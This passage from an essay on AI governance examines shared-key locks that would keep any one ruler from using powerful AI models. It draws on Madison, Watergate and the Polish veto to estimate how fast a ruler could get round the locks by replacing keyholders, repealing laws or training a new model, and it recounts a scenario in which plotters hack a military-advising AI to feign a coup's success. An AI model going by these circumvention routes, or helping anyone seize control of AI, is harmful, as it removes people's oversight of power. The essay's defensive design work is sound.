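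The draft treaty attached to the proposal is much weaker, because it leaves out the requirement for six founders to agree. It also gives companies no votes for their shares. If companies bought all 23%, only the other 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could pass any major decision alone, including an amendment to the treaty. The same would be true before the project sold any of the 23%, if only issued shares counted.

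Even if the United States won a vote, it would still need five more key shares to decrypt the weights. But the key rule has a gap in the other direction, as the table shows.

| Action | Requirement | United States alone? | Others without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Over half of votes | Yes | No |
| Major decision, main proposal | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | No | No |
| Major decision, draft treaty | Two-thirds of votes | Yes, if companies own the 23% | No |
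| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | No | Yes |
| Stopping the data centres | Any one founder | Yes | Yes |

Six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights even if the United States had just vetoed their use. This would break the written rules, but the technical lock would still open, as designed. An American president who noticed this would probably refuse to sign.

Cryptographers could make the key match the voting rule by splitting it into two numbers that add up to the key. The United States would hold one number, and any five of the other eight founders could reconstruct the other. Decrypting the weights would still take six founders, but one would have to be the United States. Any four of the other founders could still block decryption.

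### Who has the data centres

The proposal puts half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. This could defeat the requirement for several founders' consent, because today's protected chips probably can't keep the weights from a government that occupies the data centre. Once the United States had extracted the weights, it could run the model without any other founder's consent. Any other founder whose data centres ran the model could do the same, though with far fewer chips.

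For this case, MacAskill proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use. If any one of the nine founders could shut down the project alone, false alarms would be common. A switch that depended on a signal from Ottawa or Berlin would fail if American engineers disconnected the cable. Chips that needed regular licences signed by several founders would be safer, though a government with enough time might still find a way around the licence requirement.

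MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the partners owned only the chips on their own soil, destroying them would leave the United States with no rivals inside the project and half the original computing power, so a job that had taken three months would take six.

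The partners would do better to also own some of the chips inside the United States, with a way to destroy them that American guards could not disable. They could also stop supplying the machines and materials that chip factories need. The Netherlands is the only source of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so a cutoff is a serious threat, but it would take months or years to hurt a country that already had its chips. A president who had seized the weights and half of the computers could use them the same day, even if all eight partners had voted against him.

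## Could a ruler remove the locks?

The case for shared keys depends on timing. Rulers still need soldiers, officials and workers, so those people have enough leverage now to insist on shared control of AI. The hope is that the keys will go on dispersing power after AI has taken over the work and the leverage has gone. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

- The ruler can't remove the lock without the keyholders' consent.
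- He can't simply replace the keyholders.
- Doing without the lock would be slow, costly or visible.
- Keyholders and others will act together when he attacks it.

If the ruler can remove the lock, replace the keyholders or quietly manage without both, only organized resistance can stop him.

### Parchment barriers

In 1788, while Americans were debating their proposed constitution, James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 48* that experience had shown it was not enough to write down the limits of each branch of government and trust "these parchment barriers".

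Virginia's constitution required the legislature, executive and courts to be separate. But the judges and executive officials depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs. The legislature began routinely directing the executive and deciding disputes that belonged in court. In Pennsylvania, an official review in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had repeatedly broken the state's constitution. It had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed.

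In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison proposed giving the officials of each branch the means and the personal motives to resist the others. He feared legislatures more than executives, whereas with AI the greater worry is the executive. His reasoning applies to both, because a written limit needs someone in a position to enforce it.

A law that requires six of nine keyholders to approve the use of an AI model gives little protection against a ruler whose party can repeal it. Britain's veto over the use of the atomic bomb was ended by an agreement recorded in the minutes of a committee meeting.

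The best defense against a ruler who repeals the law is a technical lock. If the hardware accepts new rules only with the keyholders' signatures, repeal alone doesn't open the lock. But after repeal, the keyholders would be private citizens defying the government, which could fine or jail them until they signed.

A country could also put the rule in its constitution. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so a president with a narrow majority couldn't repeal such a rule. But adopting the rule would require the same level of support, and mistakes in it would be hard to correct.

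A ruler might not need to repeal the rule if his lawyers can reinterpret it. Forethought expects that a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

### The Saturday Night Massacre

In 1973 Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor in the US Justice Department, was investigating the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building and the attempts to cover it up. A department regulation protected him from dismissal "except for extraordinary improprieties on his part". It also said he would continue until he judged his work finished or agreed on an end date with the attorney general, so on paper nobody could abolish his job without his consent.

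Cox demanded recordings of nine conversations that President Nixon had taped, and the courts backed him. According to a later account by Cox's office, the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox on 20 October. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening, and FBI agents occupied the prosecutors' offices.

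In his letter to Bork, Nixon (1973) wrote that he expected the Justice Department, whose officials worked for him, to continue the investigation "with full vigor". On 23 October Bork cancelled the regulation and backdated the cancellation by two days. Less than three weeks later he brought it back, almost word for word, for a new prosecutor.

In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), the federal judge Gerhard Gesell ruled Cox's dismissal illegal and called the cancellation "simply a ruse" to get rid of him. By then Cox was returning to his post at Harvard and had not asked for reinstatement, so he stayed out of office despite the ruling.

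The Saturday Night Massacre is strong evidence against relying on keyholders whom the ruler can replace. Richardson and Ruckelshaus each refused to fire the special prosecutor, but Nixon needed only one official to agree. Suppose each official independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that three in a row refuse is 51% (0.8³), and the chance that ten do is 11%. A president who can keep going down the line will usually find someone who agrees. If the law had required all three to agree and had stopped Nixon from replacing them, his chance of success would have been less than 1% (0.2³).

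Bork said he had meant to resign too, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the good of the department. So even people who oppose an order may want someone to carry it out if the institution would otherwise have nobody in charge. Besides dismissing keyholders who refuse, a ruler can reward those who comply. Bork wrote that Nixon promised him the next vacant seat on the Supreme Court.

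### What the refusals achieved

Nixon got his way on Saturday but was backing down by Tuesday. The dismissal set off what his chief of staff called a "fire storm". TIME's *WATERGATE RETROSPECTIVE* lists the New York Times, the Detroit News and National Review among the publications that called on him to resign, along with TIME itself, in its first editorial in 50 years. Democratic leaders in the House agreed to an impeachment investigation. On 23 October Nixon promised to hand over the recordings. TIME's *THE CRISIS* described this as a surrender after a three-month battle.

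Meanwhile, Cox's staff decided to keep working. They got a court order that stopped anyone from removing their files, and they were back before the grand jury on Tuesday, as scheduled.

The new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, got better protection than Cox. The administration could dismiss him only with the consent of eight congressional leaders from both parties. Nixon's lawyers later argued that Jaworski had no right to take the president to court, but Nixon never dismissed him. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Nixon had to hand over more recordings, and on 9 August he resigned.

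Jaworski's protection was still only a regulation, and Bork had shown how quickly the department could cancel one. But Nixon now knew that canceling this one would probably provoke a backlash from Congress and the public.

Nobody can separate the effect of the two refusals from the effect of dismissing Cox. The refusals probably helped a good deal, because an order is hard to describe as routine when two of the president's own senior officials have given up their jobs over it. But they didn't delay Cox's dismissal by even a day. They were useful because other people still had power over Nixon. He kept the tapes throughout, and someone deliberately erased 18½ minutes of one of them, but he gave up the rest because Congress could remove him from office.

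Gesell thought Congress could pass enforceable protections for a prosecutor. Congress could try to protect AI keyholders the same way, but the Supreme Court has since limited such arrangements. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it struck down a law that let a single chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it struck down a law that prevented presidents from dismissing the head of a consumer agency at will. A president's lawyers would cite both cases against a panel that included legislators and officials he couldn't dismiss. The safest keyholders for an American system would therefore get their independence from something else, such as a judge's life tenure or another country's government.

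### The quickest way round

A lock delays a ruler only as long as the quickest way around it takes. Suppose a president wants to use a powerful model for something the keyholders won't approve. If he could appoint new keyholders in 30 days, get Congress to repeal the law in 90, or have a new model trained outside the system in five months, the lock would delay him by 30 days.

| Way round | Original law | Keyholders serve fixed terms | Repeal also needs two votes with an election between them |
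|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint new keyholders | 30 days | 3 years | 3 years |
| Repeal the law | 90 days | 90 days | 2 years |
| Train a new model | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| **Delay** | **30 days** | **90 days** | **5 months** |

Under the original law, spending money to make training a new model take two years instead of five months would add no delay, because the president would still appoint new keyholders in 30 days. Fixed terms triple the delay, and the fastest way around the locks is then to repeal the law. Once repeal is slow too, any further delay has to come from controlling chips. The president might also need less than five months, because a retrained older model or an open one might be good enough.

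A ruler can also try several ways of removing the lock at once. If three independent attempts each had a 30% chance of working within a month, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.7³). Designers who consider each attempt separately will therefore tend to overestimate how secure the lock is.

A delay is useful only if somebody knows it has started. If the president spent four of the five months secretly training a replacement model, his opponents would have one month's warning. Appointments and repeals happen in public, so they give better warning than a training run in the military's own data centres.

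The events of 1973 and 1974 give a rough idea of how much time institutions need:

| Event | Days after Cox's dismissal |
|---|---|
| Nixon agrees to hand over the first recordings | 3 |
| Gesell rules the dismissal illegal | 25 |
| The Supreme Court orders Nixon to hand over more | 277 |
| Nixon resigns | 293 |

A 30-day lock would have lasted long enough for a public outcry and a first court ruling. A five-month lock would still have opened well before the Supreme Court decided, even though the Court had skipped a stage of appeal to save time. A lock meant to hold until Congress and the courts can remove a president should probably last at least a year. Few of the designs proposed for AI would last nearly that long against a president who controlled the data centres.

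### Getting people to act together

More time doesn't help keyholders who are each waiting for someone else to object. Suppose nine keyholders all privately oppose an order. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if she sees one refusal, the third needs to see two, and so on up to the ninth, who needs to see eight. All nine end up refusing. But if the second keyholder needs to see two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses, and the ruler replaces her. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why two crowds with almost the same opinions can behave completely differently.

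A ruler can exploit this by making his success look certain. Forethought notes that coups often succeed this way, because people don't want to join the losing side. In one of its scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that advises most of the military and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A ruler could also slowly remove keyholders one at a time, each for a plausible reason, so that no single removal seemed worth a crisis.

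The keyholders' best defence is to agree beforehand what counts as an attack. For example, the law could say that if anyone dismisses a keyholder before her term ends, the others must make it public and approve nothing new until a court has reviewed the dismissal. Each would then know what the others would do, and their silence after a dismissal would be a warning sign. This rule would sometimes backfire, because a keyholder who really had taken bribes could hold up urgent work by contesting her removal, so the court would have to decide within days.

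Keyholders also need allies, because nine people can withhold signatures but can't impeach a president or strike in large numbers. In 1973 the press, Congress, the courts and the prosecutors' own staff each responded differently, and none had to wait for the others.

### Reasons to expect safeguards to survive

Although a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, Forethought gives several reasons why they would still greatly reduce the danger.

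Removing a safeguard usually hurts other powerful people. If a president stopped sharing information about the government's AI systems, opposition legislators would lose their access. If he cancelled a contract, a company would lose its veto. Those who lose out can form a coalition to resist. This argument is sensible as long as the members of the coalition have power of their own and want the same thing. But when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its contract terms, other AI companies had a commercial reason to take the work.

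Many people who might seize power are opportunists who wouldn't spend months dismantling safeguards but might act if they found themselves in sole control of a decisive AI system. Suppose that ten out of 100 leaders would seize power if it took one order that nobody would notice, but only two of those ten would do it if they had to replace the keyholders first. A lock that any of the 100 could eventually remove would still prevent eight of the ten attempts. Forethought thinks that removing easy opportunities might prevent most coup attempts. Nobody has data on how many leaders are opportunists, but this seems to be Forethought's best argument because it doesn't require the lock to be unbreakable.

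Leaders also don't know in advance who will benefit. Forethought borrows the philosophers' idea of a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Even powerful people behind the veil should want protection against a coup, since somebody else is likely to lead it. A sitting president is only partly behind the veil. He knows that he holds office now, but he also knows that he will have to leave and that an opponent may inherit whatever powers he has created. That stops being a reason for restraint if he expects to have decisive AI before the next election. Legislators should therefore adopt the rules while nobody can tell which party or company will be ahead.

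Safeguards are harder to attack when they take up little of researchers' time. If a rule takes up a month every year, a leader can get rid of it in the name of productivity, and many honest people will agree with him. He would need another excuse if it took only an hour. Forethought also points out that laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, whereas a company can easily adopt a policy and just as easily drop it.

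### The keyholders as a ruling clique

A group strong enough to stop a ruler could become a ruler itself. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, who had governed Virginia and complained that all its power had ended up with the legislature. Jefferson wrote that sharing that power among many people did not help, because "one hundred and seventy-three despots would surely be as oppressive as one". He told anyone who doubted it to look at Venice. The Venetians had elaborate rules to stop their head of state from ruling alone, but from 1297 they largely closed their governing council to new families. The noble families inside it governed for the next 500 years.

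Sharing responsibility may even make abuse easier. Madison observed that the members of Pennsylvania's unusually large executive were more willing to risk unauthorized measures because no individual had to answer for them and each member took confidence from the others. The pairs who lied together about dice behaved similarly.

Forethought considers a committee that would interpret the rules for advanced AI systems, much as courts interpret laws. If the systems always deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup by issuing outrageous interpretations. Supreme courts don't have that power today, because the army would almost certainly ignore a court that announced it was taking over the government. But an AI army trained to obey the committee would go along with such an announcement.

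So keyholders should have only as much power as their job requires. They should be able to approve or refuse requests, but not make requests themselves or give orders to the AI. A different group should approve changes to the rules, and keyholders should serve terms they can't extend. They could still demand favours in return for their approval. But a group that can only say no is much less dangerous than one that can command an army, and it is fairly easy to see when it has overstepped.

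### The case for a single ruler

Some people who worry about AI think that dividing control of it would be a mistake. The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) argues that putting one person in charge of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be less dangerous than giving such systems to many people. ASI means AI far more capable than any human.

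Part of the argument is that an advanced AI system could invent weapons and build still better AI. If many people each had one, the most vicious of them could strike first. Preventing that would take constant surveillance of everyone, which would concentrate power anyway.

The other part is about psychology. The author thinks power has made rulers cruel because they had to compete for it and feared losing it, and attributes most of the suffering under dictators to greed, incompetence and bad information. For example, a Soviet official promised Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he ruined production for years. On this view, a ruler who was completely secure, had limitless wealth and got honest advice from a superintelligence would have no such reasons to hurt anyone, and would probably become a better person over decades of reflection.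 The author gives a 90% to 99% chance of good or very good results, and a 1% to 10% chance of very bad ones.

A reader replied that this amounted to saying "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader also objected that we normally call people evil when they torture and rob others for a small gain, so having a motive is no defence. The author answered that a ruler with a superintelligence would have nothing to gain from torture or robbery, and that most people, including powerful ones, have more empathy than sadism.

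The psychological argument is weak support for such a drastic step. The author admits that the evidence is indirect, since nobody has ever held this kind of power. The author also admits that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and a ruler would have to win that competition before secure power could improve him. Even a 5% chance of a very bad outcome is far too high if nobody can ever remove him. The author would rather slow down or pause AI development than take this risk.

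The argument about weapons is much better, but it doesn't count against shared keys. Suppose a million people each had a superintelligence, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it for mass murder. The chance that at least one did would be 63%. Any of them could act alone, as with nuclear pre-delegation. With shared keys, there is one guarded system that nobody can use alone.

The author thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because a truly horrible person would be less likely to have full control. If each possible ruler has a 5% chance of being horrible, the chance that at least five of nine independently chosen keyholders are horrible is about one in 30,000. The author also suggests that groups might use encryption to share control of the surveillance needed to stop dangerous weapons, which would be a form of multi-party authorization.

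The essay and Jefferson's remark about despots are compatible. Nine keyholders are unlikely to share one member's taste for cruelty, but they could easily all want to stay in charge. They might also fight one another for sole control, and the essay's case for a group assumes an AI system that would not let any member gain from doing so.

### Deadlock in an emergency

Approval rules can also paralyse a government. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any one member of parliament could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed members to do this, and in the late 18th century Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves. The veto was only one reason for the country's weakness, but a government is badly designed if an enemy can stop it by bribing one person. If decisions needed six of nine keyholders, an enemy would have to bribe four to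 block one.

Suppose a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, the defenders need a restricted model to stop it, and only five keyholders agree. An emergency clause could let three keyholders approve the model's use for 72 hours. But the clause is also an obvious way to bypass the lock. If the president could declare the emergency alone, the 30-day delay in the earlier example could be cut to a few hours.

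Rulers do use emergencies this way. The Pennsylvania review found that the state's executive had also broken the constitution often. Madison noted that many of these breaches were either directly caused by the war or recommended by Congress or the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to claim emergency powers.

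An emergency clause should therefore allow only a short list of defensive acts, such as repairing the power grid's software. It should expire automatically after three days, and renewing it should require the normal six signatures. It should never let anyone replace keyholders or change the rules. With these limits, a president who invented an emergency would gain little that could help in a coup.

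### Rivals without such rules

A country that waits for approvals may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two countries each take 26 weeks to develop a new generation of AI models. One is 13 weeks ahead but spends two extra weeks on approvals for each generation. It would lose its lead after six and a half generations, or about three and a half years. If the approvals took ten weeks, it would lose its lead in 11 months.

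Faster progress makes the problem worse. If AI systems did most of the research and each generation took only four weeks, a two-week approval would use up the same lead in nine months. Forethought expects military competition to push governments into deploying AI systems before their safeguards are ready, and in a crisis people could easily dismiss the risk of a coup as speculation.

The most serious practical objection to approval rules is that requiring approval for every training run could make a country lose its lead. Requiring approval to use armed drones at home would not have that effect. Keyholders can also review a training run while engineers are preparing it, so a two-week review delays the run by only a few days.

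A rival country's leader might accept similar limits if he was afraid of losing the race. He would gladly restrict his generals but would be much less willing to share his own control, so an agreement between the two countries would need inspections that covered the leaders as well. Without such an agreement, supporters of shared keys have to accept some risk of falling behind. But abandoning the keys to win may not benefit citizens, since their own ruler could then use the winning system against them.

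### When the ruler needs nobody

A president who attacks the lock today still depends on people who might object. AI could end that dependence bit by bit.

| What a ruler needs | Who can withhold it | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Soldiers and police | Armed drones and robots |
| Work | Employees and officials | AI systems |
| Money | Taxpayers and lenders | Revenue from AI companies |
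| Chips | Foreign suppliers | Factories at home, after some years |
| Permission to use the AI | Keyholders | New keyholders, or a model without a lock |

A ruler's need for citizens' taxes may matter as much as the need for soldiers. Forethought compares AI to oil. Governments funded by natural resources instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, an effect known as the resource curse. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered or went on strike.

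At first the lock would protect the keyholders. A ruler can't replace his army with drones if six of nine keyholders have to approve them and four refuse. The keyholders' most important decisions might therefore be about plans that look like ordinary modernization, such as automating the last police units that could disobey an order. They should treat such plans as more dangerous than most weapons, and could require eight approvals instead of six. Forethought similarly recommends that employees of AI projects keep their influence over AI development even after AI systems could do their jobs.

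Keeping people in those jobs would be expensive, and the rule requiring it would be another limit that existed only on paper. If it failed, the keyholders' only remaining leverage would be their signatures. They couldn't strike, withhold taxes or count on an army that might take their side. A chip would still check for their signatures whether or not anyone supported them. But the ruler would control the building, and an AI workforce could speed up every way around the lock, perhaps cutting the time to build a replacement model from five months to five weeks.

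The case for a single ruler reaches the same conclusion from the opposing side. A ruler with a superintelligence would not need human labour or fear rebellion, so his treatment of everyone, including the keyholders, would depend entirely on what he wanted. The keyholders could hope that he respected the arrangement, or that he had never been able to get a model that wasn't subject to it.

To do more than hope that a ruler leaves the locks in place, keyholders would need to control something the ruler can't quickly replace. For example, foreign governments might control the machines that make chips, or a separate force with its own officers and AI supplier could guard the data centres. Keyholders would have to arrange this while the ruler still needs people.

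Even a very good lock would be at risk over a long enough time. Suppose a ruler has a 2% chance of removing it in any given year. The lock would have a 92% chance of surviving a four-year term, but only a 49% chance of surviving 35 years. People can restore a lock while they still have leverage over the ruler, as in 1973, when public anger got the special prosecutor's protection restored within three weeks. Once a ruler has an AI workforce that obeys only him, the first successful removal would probably be permanent.
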